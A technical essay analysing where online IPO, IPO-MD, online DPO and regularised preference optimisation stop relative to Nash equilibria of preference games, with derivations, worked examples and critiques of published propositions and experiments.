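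Because the gradient ignores how the policy affects the sampling, online IPO does at any single update exactly what offline IPO would do with μ = π. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the offline loss has zero gradient only at π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ). Setting μ = π shows that the online update is zero exactly when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the fixed-point condition of the regularised preference game, and only the equilibrium policy satisfies it. The result is Proposition 4.1 in Calandriello and colleagues' paper. It does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it also holds for cyclic preferences.

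### The same update as self-play

The connection also holds away from the equilibrium. Self-play trains a policy by gradient ascent on its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Calandriello and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that online IPO updates the policy in the same direction on average.

Take one pair of responses and write h for h_π(y, y′) and p for p(y ≻ y′). Averaging the IPO loss over the rater's answer gives

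p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))² = h² − (2p − 1)h/τ + 1/(4τ²).

Its gradient is (2h − (2p − 1)/τ)∇h, where ∇h = ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′). Swapping y and y′ changes the sign of both factors. Since both responses come from π, the two parts of ∇h contribute equally, and the expected gradient is

2 E[(2h − (2p − 1)/τ) ∇log π(y)].

Now hold y fixed and average over y′. The average of h is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) minus KL(π‖π_ref), and the average of p is the win rate p(y ≻ π). Any term that is the same for every y drops out, because probabilities sum to one and so ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π. What remains is

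−(4/τ) E[(p(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) ∇log π(y)].

The expectation is the self-play gradient. Its win rate comes from the payoff and its logarithm from the KL penalty. Gradient descent subtracts the loss gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so an online IPO step is 4/τ times a self-play step.

Calandriello and colleagues call the two updates identical, leaving out the factor of 4/τ. This factor would matter with plain gradient descent, since at τ = 0.1 and the same learning rate, an online IPO step would be 40 times as large as a self-play step. Their code minimises τ times the IPO loss, so the factor is 4 whatever the value of τ.

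The derivation needs responses sampled from the current policy. If they came from an older version, ∇log π(y) would no longer average to zero, and the win rates would be measured against that older version.

Online IPO can also give less noisy updates. It adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas the self-play method that Calandriello and colleagues compare it with adjusts only one. In their set-up, using both responses never increases the variance, because the two-response estimate is the average of two estimates with the same distribution. They give a condition for this result that is unnecessary, but when it holds, the variance falls by at least half.

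### Offline and online IPO in the cyclic example

With uniform offline data and τ = 0.1, IPO gives (A, B, C) the probabilities (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). Suppose training reaches that policy and then switches to online data. The direction of the next update depends on each response's net payoff, which is its win rate against the current policy minus τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)):

| Response | π(y) | Win rate p(y ≻ π) | τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) | Net payoff |
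|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.512 | 0.069 | 0.442 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.258 | −0.131 | 0.389 |
| C | 0.245 | 0.558 | −0.031 | 0.588 |

The average net payoff under π is 0.473. Online IPO raises the scores of responses with above-average net payoffs and lowers the others, so it moves the policy towards C. Offline IPO would leave the policy unchanged, because in its data A still wins 60% of comparisons against a uniform opponent.

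At the game's equilibrium, (0.387, 0.129, 0.484), all three net payoffs are about 0.488 and the online update is zero. Moving from offline to online data has changed the most likely response from A to C without changing the loss formula, the temperature or the preferences. (Calandriello and colleagues plot a three-response example of their own, but two pairs in the printed table have probabilities that sum to 0.9 instead of 1.)

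Convergence also depends on how often the data are refreshed. If developers repeatedly collect a large batch from the latest policy and train offline IPO to its optimum on that batch, each round produces the exact best reply to the previous policy. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.05, these rounds spiral away from the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium is a stationary point of the procedure.

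### A stationary point of a moving loss

Proposition 4.1's description of the equilibrium as the "minimiser" of the online IPO objective is correct only if the sampling distribution stays fixed at the equilibrium policy. In training, the distribution changes with the policy, and the policy with the lowest loss on its own samples can differ from the equilibrium.

In the two-response example at τ = 0.1, online IPO stops at the equilibrium, where y₁ has probability 0.953, even though the expected loss on the policy's own samples is lower before that point. The loss starts at 25.0 for the uniform reference policy, falls to 22.9 when y₁ has probability 0.78, and then rises to 24.2 at the equilibrium. It rises because the policy produces fewer pairs with two different responses, and those are the pairs on which it has reduced the loss. The equilibrium is therefore more accurately called a "stationary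 point" than a minimum, and a developer who stopped training at the lowest recorded loss would stop too early.

For a zero update to imply an equilibrium, the policy must also be able to represent every distribution over responses. Suppose the policy in the cyclic example must give B and C equal probability. At τ = 0.1, online IPO then stops at (0.691, 0.154, 0.154), which is the best reply to itself among the allowed policies. But C beats this policy 55% of the time, and a player free to move probability from B to C would gain. Language models cannot represent every policy either, so the same thing can happen to them, though less obviously.

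*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that the policy class contains the equilibrium. Training can therefore stop at the equilibrium, but the assumption alone doesn't rule out other stopping points.

Neither proposition proves that training converges. If the policy has one score per response and starts close to the equilibrium, small steps lead towards the equilibrium at any temperature. Because p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 changes sign when the responses swap places, the preferences only rotate the scores around the equilibrium to first order, while the KL penalty pulls them inwards. This argument does not cover large steps or distant starting points.

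Progress can also be slow because the update to a response's score is proportional to the probability of that response. A response that the policy has almost stopped producing therefore recovers slowly, even if it would now win. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, tested online IPO on random preferences over ten responses, with exact gradients and one score per response. Even in this simple setting, it did not converge linearly, meaning that its distance from the equilibrium did not shrink by a roughly constant factor per step. They used the same nominal step size for every method, so part of the slowness may come from online IPO's smaller effective steps. Their own method draws the response pairs from a uniform distribution and only the opponent's response from the current policy, so the update is no longer scaled by the response's probability.

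Later convergence proofs concern different updates. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), for example, proves that the latest policy converges in mirror-descent self-play with shrinking step sizes on a game estimated from data. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) credit Calandriello and colleagues (2024) with explicit convergence guarantees for IPO-MD, the variant of online IPO that mixes in the reference policy. However, the 2024 paper identifies where IPO-MD's updates vanish without proving that training reaches such a point.

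### IPO-MD

IPO-MD uses the same loss as online IPO but draws both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture, m ∝ π^(1−β) π_ref^β. Setting β = 0 gives online IPO, and β = 1 gives IPO trained on pairs from the reference policy. Mixing π with the original data distribution μ instead would interpolate between online and offline IPO, but developers often can't sample from μ.

Because IPO-MD is offline IPO with μ = m at each update, it can stop only at the best reply to m. Nash-MD with a fixed β stops at the same policy, so the earlier result for Nash-MD carries over, and the mixture m solves the game at temperature τ/(1 − β). This is Proposition 5.2 of Calandriello and colleagues. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.1, the stationary policies are:

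| β | Trained policy π (A, B, C) | Mixture m (A, B, C) | Temperature of the game that m solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.387, 0.129, 0.484) | (0.387, 0.129, 0.484) | 0.100 |
| 0.125 | (0.402, 0.119, 0.479) | (0.398, 0.138, 0.464) | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | (0.479, 0.094, 0.427) | (0.419, 0.186, 0.396) | 0.200 |
| 1 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | Infinite |

A small β changes the result only slightly. As β grows, the opponent moves towards the reference policy and the trained policy moves towards the offline answer. A overtakes C by β = 0.5. To get the equilibrium at a chosen temperature, a developer could train at 1 − β times that temperature and deploy the mixture. For language models, Calandriello and colleagues approximate the mixture token by token, as in Nash-MD, so the equilibrium result holds only approximately in their experiments.

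Nash-MD and IPO-MD have the same stopping point, but Nash-MD updates the policy on responses drawn from the current policy π, while IPO-MD uses responses drawn from m. IPO-MD therefore keeps training on responses that the reference policy produces but the current policy has become less likely to give.

Calandriello and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the expected gradients, apart from a constant factor. Their proof relies on ∇log π(y) averaging to zero under m, which is false for β > 0. If the policy has one score per response, the component of this average for response y is m(y) − π(y). The correct IPO-MD gradient first subtracts the average net payoff under m from each response's net payoff. The published formula omits this subtraction, so it is generally not zero at the stopping point. The stopping point is still right, because it follows directly from the result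 for offline IPO.

### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues tested the online methods on summarising articles. They started from a 770-million-parameter model already trained to write summaries, and fitted a 3-billion-parameter preference model to about 93,000 human comparisons. RLHF used a reward model of the same size. PaLM 2 judged the final summaries on 2,000 prompts per comparison. They trained each method with three random seeds and averaged the nine comparisons between each pair of methods.

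| Opponent | Win rate of online IPO | Win rate of IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| RLHF | 79.1% | 77.8% |

The standard deviation over the nine comparisons was 2.4 percentage points for online IPO against IPO-MD, so the experiment does not show which of the two is better. Both beat all the other methods. Their margin over RLHF is probably too large, because the researchers chose the settings and checkpoints for every method except RLHF by win rate against one fixed RLHF model.

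The researchers interpret the results as a sign that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. This evidence is indirect, because PaLM 2 was the judge while a different model defined the preferences in the game, and the researchers did not measure how much an opponent could gain against each policy. The comparison with Nash-MD is also a poor test of whether the equilibrium is a good goal, because Nash-MD and IPO-MD have the same stopping point at the same τ and β. The 60.8% win rate must come from how the methods were trained, including the settings chosen for each.

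Those settings differed widely. For the methods other than RLHF, the reported search covered temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. The best were 1 for online IPO and IPO-MD, 5 for DPO and 10 for SLiC. Nash-MD used 0.008, well below that range, and a lower learning rate. IPO-MD and Nash-MD both used β = 0.125.

In the temperature sweep, IPO and DPO performed similarly at low temperatures, but IPO's win rate fell much faster as τ rose. Much of this difference may arise because the two methods scale τ differently. Close to the reference policy, DPO behaves like IPO at a quarter of the temperature, so DPO at τ = 5 corresponds to IPO at τ = 1.25, near the value of 1 that worked best for IPO. Online IPO also took longer to reach its best performance when regularisation was stronger.

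The chosen temperature gives another reason to doubt that the trained policies had reached the equilibrium. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at τ = 1 the fixed-point condition can change the odds between any two responses by at most a factor of e. The RLHF model had been selected for its performance against the starting model, so it was probably the stronger of the two. If the starting model won no more than half its comparisons with the RLHF model, a policy at the exact equilibrium could win at most 73%, whoever the judge was. Online IPO won 79%, so unless the implementation or evaluation differed from the published description, it had moved further from the starting model than a policy at equilibrium could.

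Online IPO and DPO also clearly outperformed their offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the task strongly favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries to learn from. These 2024 results cover one task and one fairly small policy, and the researchers call for tests on larger conversational models.

A later experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports part of the ranking. When they trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts from a safety dataset, online IPO beat the same policy-gradient form of Nash-MD in 61% to 62% of comparisons. The model that supplied the preferences during training also judged these comparisons.

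## Does DPO solve the preference game when its data come from the current policy?

Online DPO gets its comparisons the same way as online IPO but uses the logistic loss, and it generally stops at a different policy. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, it stops at the RLHF policy, which solves the game with logit payoff. Otherwise, it usually solves neither that game nor the preference game exactly, but it often stops close to the equilibrium of the preference game at a quarter of the temperature.

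### Where online DPO stops

Let s(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) be the reward that the current policy π implies. DPO then predicts that raters prefer y to y′ with probability σ(s(y) − s(y′)). For one pair, with p short for p(y ≻ y′), the loss averaged over the rater's answer is

−p log σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − (1 − p) log σ(s(y′) − s(y)).

Its derivative with respect to the gap s(y) − s(y′) is the predicted probability minus the true one. Now average over y′ drawn from π. The true probabilities average to the win rate p(y ≻ π), and the predictions average to a predicted win rate,

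q(y) = Σ_y′ π(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)).

If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the expected update to the score of y is proportional to π(y)(p(y ≻ π) − q(y)). Online DPO is therefore stationary, among policies that give every response some probability, exactly when

p(y ≻ π) = Σ_y′ π(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)) for every y.

Offline DPO also matches win rates, but against a fixed μ. In the cyclic example, online DPO at τ = 0.4 stops here:

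| Response | π(y) | Implied reward s(y) | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.385 | 0.058 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| B | 0.128 | −0.383 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| C | 0.487 | 0.152 | 0.526 | 0.526 |

The win rates match even though every pairwise prediction is wrong. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, but DPO predicts 61%. They prefer A to C 40% of the time, but DPO predicts 48%. The error against B is larger, but the policy produces C nearly four times as often as B, so the two errors cancel in A's win rate.

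### Bradley–Terry preferences

If p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), the reward implied by the RLHF policy is r plus a constant. Every pairwise prediction is then correct, so the win rates match too. This is Theorem F.7 of Calandriello and colleagues, who conclude that the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO. (The printed theorem also calls it a critical point of offline IPO for any μ, but the proof concerns offline DPO. In the two-response example at τ = 1, IPO gives y₁ a probability of 0.574, not RLHF's 0.8.)

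The RLHF policy is the only stationary policy that gives every response some probability. Any such stationary policy minimises the offline DPO loss with μ equal to itself, and under the Bradley–Terry model the RLHF policy is the only minimum of that loss. Online DPO therefore has the same solution as the game with logit payoff at the same temperature.

Offline DPO can move almost all of the policy's probability to an unrated response. Online sampling also prevents this, because the policy would then produce that response and receive comparisons involving it. A response with zero probability would still never be sampled.

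For online DPO to match RLHF, the policy class must also contain the RLHF policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that online DPO cannot close the gap to RLHF when the class is too restricted.

In the one-parameter class that Gopalan and colleagues constructed, online DPO comes close to the RLHF solution but does not exactly reproduce it. At τ = 1, it gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities of (0.626, 0.111, 0.263), compared with (0.664, 0.091, 0.245) for RLHF. The average rewards are 1.36 for online DPO and 1.42 for RLHF, and the RLHF objective J differs by only about 0.002. Offline DPO trained mostly on comparisons of the middle and worst responses had an average reward of 0.85, a failure that online sampling avoids here.

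### Why the preference game has a different solution

At the equilibrium of the preference game, τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the win rate p(y ≻ π) plus a constant. The implied reward is therefore the win rate itself, up to that constant. Writing w(y) for the equilibrium win rate, online DPO at the same temperature is stationary there if and only if

w(y) = Σ_y′ π(y′) σ(w(y) − w(y′)) for every y.

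This is Lemma F.5 of Calandriello and colleagues. The condition is hard to meet because the logistic function is too flat. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so a small lead in win rate raises the predicted preference by only about a quarter as much. At the equilibrium of the cyclic example with τ = 0.4, the two sides are:

| Response | Equilibrium probability | True win rate | Win rate predicted by DPO at τ = 0.4 |
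|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.399 | 0.564 | 0.516 |
| B | 0.249 | 0.376 | 0.469 |
| C | 0.352 | 0.515 | 0.504 |

Each predicted win rate is only about a quarter as far from one half as the true win rate. Online DPO would therefore raise the scores of A and C, lower B's, and move further from the reference policy.

With two responses, the calculation is exact. If raters prefer y₁ with probability p, the difference between the responses' win rates is p − 1/2 whatever the policy is. The condition reduces to p = σ(p − 1/2), which holds only at p = 1/2. In the two-response example, p is 0.8 but the right side is 0.574. This result is Theorem F.6, and Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online DPO and online IPO are different objectives for two responses unless raters are indifferent.

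For more responses, they say only that the condition seems difficult to satisfy. A short proof, which their paper does not contain, extends the negative result to any number of responses. Let y be the response with the highest equilibrium win rate. For x ≥ 0, σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4, and w(y) − w(y′) is never negative. The predicted win rate of y is therefore at most

Σ_y′ π(y′) [1/2 + (w(y) − w(y′))/4] = 1/2 + (w(y) − 1/2)/4,

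because the average win rate of a policy against itself is 1/2. If the predicted win rate equals w(y), then

w(y) − 1/2 ≤ (w(y) − 1/2)/4,

which is possible only if w(y) ≤ 1/2. So the highest win rate is no more than the average, and every win rate must be exactly 1/2. The fixed-point condition of the game then reduces to π = π_ref.

Online DPO and the preference game therefore have the same solution at the same temperature only when the equilibrium is the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues give one such case in Remark F.8, rock-paper-scissors with equally strong preferences and a uniform reference policy. The preferences need not be symmetric. If the reference policy in the cyclic example were the von Neumann winner, (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), both methods would leave it unchanged at any temperature.

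Moderately raising DPO's temperature does not remove the difference. If DPO's temperature is k times the game's, the implied reward at the equilibrium is k w(y) plus a constant, and the inequality becomes

w(y) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4)(w(y) − 1/2).

For k below 4, this again forces every win rate to be 1/2. At k = 4 the inequality alone allows other values, but σ(x) is strictly less than 1/2 + x/4 for every positive x, so all the win rates must still be equal. The negative result therefore holds whenever DPO's temperature is at most four times the game's.

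Above that ratio, exact matches can occur. With two responses, the ratio required for a match is log(p/(1 − p))/(p − 1/2), which is 4.62 at p = 0.8 and 9.4 at p = 0.99. With three or more responses, different win rates usually require different ratios, so no single temperature makes them all match.

### A quarter of the temperature

The same flatness that rules out an exact match leads to a good approximation. For small gaps in implied reward, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Putting this into the stationarity condition gives

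p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 ≈ (s(y) − s̄)/4,

where s̄ is the average implied reward under π. Replacing s(y) by τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/(τ/4)), approximately.

This is the equilibrium condition of the preference game at temperature τ/4. Tang and colleagues get the same factor of 1/4 when they expand the losses near the reference. Here it applies to the point where online training stops, and the policy may be far from the reference as long as the implied rewards stay close together.

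The cyclic example shows how close the approximation can be:

| Method | Temperature | Probabilities of (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 0.4 | (0.385, 0.128, 0.487) |
| Preference game | 0.1 | (0.387, 0.129, 0.484) |
| Preference game | 0.4 | (0.399, 0.249, 0.352) |
| Game with logit payoff | 0.4 | (0.376, 0.087, 0.537) |

Online DPO and the preference game at τ = 0.1 differ by at most about 0.003 in any probability. They agree this closely even though raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, because the approximation depends on gaps in the implied reward, and the gap between A and B is only 0.44. At that value, the logistic function gives 0.608 and the straight line gives 0.610. The game with logit payoff uses the full log-odds of 2.20 for A over B, so its solution is further away.

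Without a cycle to hold the gaps down, the approximation can fail. With two responses, the implied reward gap must equal the log-odds, which grow without limit as p approaches 1. The approximation replaces them with 4(p − 1/2), which never exceeds 2. The table compares the probability of y₁ under online DPO at τ = 1 with its probability in the preference game at τ = 0.25, using a uniform reference:

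| p(y₁ ≻ y₂) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 4(p − 1/2) | Online DPO | Preference game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.800 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.900 | 0.832 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| Approaching 1 | Unlimited | Approaching 2 | Approaching 1 | Approaching 0.881 |

The overfitting contrast between DPO and IPO remains when the data come from the current policy. Fresh samples do not bound DPO's logit, so an opponent that always loses still pushes the policy towards certainty.

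If π_ref gives every response some probability, the stationary policies of online DPO approach a solution of the preference game without a penalty as τ falls to zero. A response that keeps a positive probability in the limit has an implied reward approaching zero, because τ multiplies a logarithm that stays bounded. No response's implied reward can stay above zero, since π(y) ≤ 1 means that s(y) ≤ τ log(1/π_ref(y)). So in the limit, no response has a predicted win rate above one half against the policy. The true win rates at a stationary policy equal the predicted ones, so no response beats the limiting policy, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

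In the cyclic example, online DPO gives (0.235, 0.125, 0.640) at τ = 0.1 and approaches (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) as τ falls to 0. The solution of the game with logit payoff approaches (0.135, 0.135, 0.730) instead, so online DPO does not generally solve that game outside the Bradley–Terry model. If a Condorcet winner exists, online DPO's stationary policy puts almost all its probability on that response at a low enough temperature, but offline DPO can favour another response at every temperature for some choices of μ.

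### Does a stationary policy always exist?

Calandriello and colleagues do not prove that online DPO has a stationary point for general preferences, or that it has only one. Wills and colleagues analyse preferences outside the Bradley–Terry model but keep the sampling distribution fixed. When training repeatedly updates its own data, a solution may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the data jump as the model changes. No model is optimal for the data it causes, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

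Online DPO avoids this problem if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and π_ref gives every response some probability. For any policy π that also gives every response some probability, offline DPO with μ = π has an optimum. A stationary point is a policy π that equals this optimum. The fitted rewards change continuously with π, so a stationary point exists if they also stay within fixed bounds.

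To find the bounds, we can order the responses by fitted reward and split them into an upper and a lower group at any gap between neighbouring rewards. The fitted reward reproduces every win rate against μ, and the errors on pairs within a group cancel, so the predicted preference for the upper group, averaged over cross-group pairs, must equal the true average. If M is the largest log-odds of any true preference, the gap cannot exceed M, because otherwise every cross-group prediction would be above the highest true probability. K responses have K − 1 such gaps, so the highest and lowest rewards differ by at most (K − 1)M, whatever π is.

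By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Applying the theorem to the fitted rewards then guarantees that online DPO has a stationary policy, with or without cycles.

This stationary policy is also unique. Suppose π and ρ are both stationary and give every response some probability, with implied rewards s and t. Average the condition for π over responses drawn from ρ, and the condition for ρ over responses drawn from π. The true win rates p(ρ ≻ π) and p(π ≻ ρ) sum to 1, so the predicted ones must too. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), this means

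Σ_y Σ_y′ ρ(y) π(y′) [σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − σ(t(y) − t(y′))] = 0.

The bracket changes sign when y and y′ swap places. Together, the two orders of a pair contribute

[ρ(y)π(y′) − ρ(y′)π(y)] × [σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − σ(t(y) − t(y′))].

Suppose s − t is larger at y than at y′. The second bracket is then positive. Since s − t = τ log(π/ρ), the ratio π/ρ is also larger at y, which makes the first bracket negative. If s − t is smaller at y, both signs reverse. Every pair therefore contributes a negative amount unless s − t is the same for both responses. The contributions sum to zero, so s − t must be constant, and therefore π = ρ.

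### Does training reach it?

As with online IPO, the stationary policy of online DPO need not have the lowest loss on its own samples. In the two-response example at τ = 1, that loss is lowest when y₁ has a probability of about 0.72, but online DPO continues until the probability is 0.80. Convergence therefore has to mean convergence to the stationary point, not to the policy with the lowest loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* draws the same distinction between stable and optimal models.

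If the policy has one score per response, small gradient steps that start close to that point lead towards it at any temperature, as they do in online IPO. In DPO, the curvature of the logistic loss pulls the scores inwards.

A global result is available for a slightly different update, in which one divides each score's update by the response's probability. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the KL divergence from the stationary policy π⋆ to the current policy π changes at the rate

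Σ_y Σ_y′ π⋆(y) π(y′) [σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − σ(s⋆(y) − s⋆(y′))],

where s⋆ is the reward that π⋆ implies. This is the sum from the uniqueness proof with ρ = π⋆, so it is negative until the policies coincide, and the policy converges from any starting point that gives every response some probability. The argument does not cover ordinary gradient descent, noisy updates or large steps.

Large steps can fail badly. Chen and colleagues study rounds in which developers collect comparisons from the latest policy and then train DPO to its optimum. They consider a symmetric cycle of three responses, each preferred to the next with probability 1/2 + a, and a uniform reference. The uniform policy is stationary, but if all the data come from the latest policy, the rounds do not settle there when

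τ ≤ 4a/√3.

For a = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.69. The corresponding threshold for IPO is a/√3, or about 0.17, which is again smaller by a factor of four. Linearising the same procedure in the asymmetric cyclic example gives a slow inward spiral at τ = 0.4, where each round reduces a small deviation by about 4% on average. At τ = 0.2, each round increases it by about 70%.

Mixing in data from a fixed distribution makes the rounds more stable. Chen and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to a unique policy from any starting point if the temperature is high enough and a constant share of the data comes from that distribution. They assume that fitted rewards stay bounded, which is true when no preference is certain, by the gap argument above.

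Their sufficient condition is very conservative. With three responses and half the data from a uniform distribution, it requires a temperature of at least 72, whereas in the symmetric cycle with a = 0.3, the uniform policy is locally stable at temperatures above about 0.35. The condition also gives no guarantee when all the data come from the current policy, because no fixed distribution then keeps every response's sampling probability above a minimum.

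Iterated RLHF faces a related difficulty. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that a standard convergence guarantee does not apply, because a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. In the exact KL-regularised solution, a change in reward affects log-probabilities in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, so this sensitivity is limited at a fixed τ but grows as τ falls.

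All these results assume a fixed reference policy, but developers sometimes replace π_ref with the latest policy after each round. The penalty then no longer holds the policy near its starting point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each round multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(r(y)/τ). In the two-response example at τ = 1, the probability of y₁ is 0.80 after one round, 0.94 after two and 0.985 after three. Chen and colleagues prove that such rounds lead to a deterministic policy for a broader class of consistently ordered preferences. In their symmetric cycle, however, the uniform policy is unstable at every temperature.

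A partial refresh makes the next round's reference proportional to π^α π_ref^(1−α). At a stationary point, this is equivalent to keeping the original reference and lowering the temperature from τ to (1 − α)τ. With α = 0.5, online DPO at τ = 0.4 therefore has the same stationary policy as online DPO with a fixed reference at τ = 0.2. That policy is close to the solution of the preference game at τ = 0.05.

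## Does DPO solve a game against a reward model?

DPO with an added supervised term solves a game between a policy and a reward function. The policy player maximises the reward, and the reward player minimises it while still fitting the raters' comparisons. In plain DPO, the reward player only fits the comparisons, so it does not oppose the policy player.

Games between two policies handle preferences that no reward can describe. A game against a reward usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model and addresses the problem of a reward that fits the data but is inaccurate where data are sparse. Suppose again that the reference is uniform over three responses and raters only compare y₁ with y₂. A reward model could give y₃ a reward of 5 without fitting the comparisons any worse. If the other two responses had rewards of log 4 and 0, the RLHF policy at τ = 1 would then produce y₃ 97% of the time.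 Researchers call this failure overoptimisation. Pessimistic methods guard against it by choosing a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward that the data don't rule out.

### From the game to the loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, define the payoff

Φ(π, r) = λ[Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ π_base(y) r(y) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r).

The policy player maximises Φ and the reward player minimises it. L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss from the first stage of RLHF, and λ > 0 is the adversarial weight (η in the paper). Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so the payoff measures the policy's average reward relative to that of a fixed baseline policy, π_base. The reward player can reduce Φ by lowering the reward of responses that the policy produces more often than the baseline does, but if the new reward fits the comparisons worse,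 L(r) increases, which raises Φ.

The pessimistic goal is the policy with the best worst case, max_π min_r Φ. Finding it directly would mean working out the worst reward for every policy. The opposite order, min_r max_π Φ, is much easier, because the best policy for a given reward is the RLHF policy π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Its average reward minus the KL penalty is τ log Z, so the reward player has to minimise

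λ[τ log Z − Σ π_base(y) r(y)] + L(r).

The change of variables from DPO now removes the reward. Substituting r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z cancels τ log Z and turns the bracket into −τ Σ π_base(y) log π_r(y) plus a constant. L(r) equals the DPO loss of π_r. The problem is therefore to minimise

L_DPO(π) − λτ Σ π_base(y) log π(y).

The second term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from π_base. Liu and colleagues call the combined method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). In their experiments, π_base is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset. With this choice, the second term adds almost no computation, since DPO already calculates the log-probabilities of those responses.

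### When the order of play does not matter

The derivation finds the best reward when the policy is chosen in response to it, but the goal was to find the best policy when the reward is chosen second. Liu and colleagues use a minimax theorem to show that the two orders give the same value. Φ is concave in the policy because the reward terms are linear in the policy and the KL penalty is convex. They assume that the set of allowed rewards is compact, which rules out rewards that grow without limit, and that Φ is "convex-like" in the reward. The second condition holds if the set of rewards is convex, because L is convex and the other terms are linear in r.

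Equal values imply that the pessimistic policy is a best reply to the reward from the easier problem. The KL penalty makes that best reply unique, so both orders give the same policy. Equal values alone would not guarantee this.

This theorem assumes that the set of rewards is convex, but the rewards that a neural network of fixed size can represent don't form a convex set. Averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same size can reproduce. The equivalence is therefore an idealisation for neural networks, although developers can still train on the combined loss.

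### What happens at zero adversarial weight

At λ = 0, the supervised term disappears and the loss is that of plain DPO. The payoff also reduces to L(r), which does not depend on the policy, so every policy is equally good in the game. Plain DPO therefore solves the game only in a degenerate sense, because recovering its policy requires an added rule that the policy be a best response to the fitted reward. With that rule, the procedure is ordinary RLHF, in which the reward player fits the data without regard to the policy.

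For λ > 0, the solution satisfies a simple condition. The reward player cannot gain by changing the reward of any one response, so for every y,

λ(π(y) − π_base(y)) = share of comparisons that y wins − share that the reward predicts.

In the two-response example with a uniform baseline, τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.773 instead of DPO's 0.8. The reward predicts that y₁ wins 77.3% of comparisons, which is 2.7 percentage points too low.

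If no rater has compared a response, both shares are zero, and the policy must give that response exactly its baseline probability. Otherwise the reward player could raise or lower its reward without limit and at no cost. The choice of baseline therefore decides what happens to y₃ in the three-response example:

| Loss, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.1 | y₁ beats y₂ 80% of the time | y₁ always beats y₂ |
|---|---|---|
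| Plain DPO | Any policy with π(y₁) = 4π(y₂) | π(y₂) approaches 0, y₃ undetermined |
| DPO + supervised term, baseline = preferred responses | (0.800, 0.200, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| DPO + supervised term, baseline = reference | (0.521, 0.146, 0.333) | (0.646, 0.021, 0.333) |

With preferred responses as the baseline, the policy stops producing y₃ altogether, even if y₃ would have been the best response. The supervised term doesn't reduce overfitting to unanimous comparisons here, since it also pushes the policy towards y₁. The optimum stays finite if the baseline is the reference policy instead.

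Liu and colleagues illustrate their method, RPO, with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the best response beats the middle one. DPO can put half the probability on the worst response, whereas RPO always gives the best. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the middle response would win that comparison 38% of the time, and in those cases RPO would always give the middle response.

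The added term also does not lead to the equilibrium of the preference game, because the reward player can choose only a reward and no reward can represent a preference cycle. In the cyclic example with uniform data, reference and baseline, the term pulls all three probabilities towards one third, but A remains the most likely response at any finite λ.

### When the reward is simpler than the policy

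Replacing the reward with a policy also assumes that the two can express the same preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to prove that ordinary RLHF and DPO have the same optima.

In practice, training with a reward model and fresh samples often beats direct offline training. Swamy and colleagues find most support for the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing a good one, so a relatively simple reward may be enough. In that case, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

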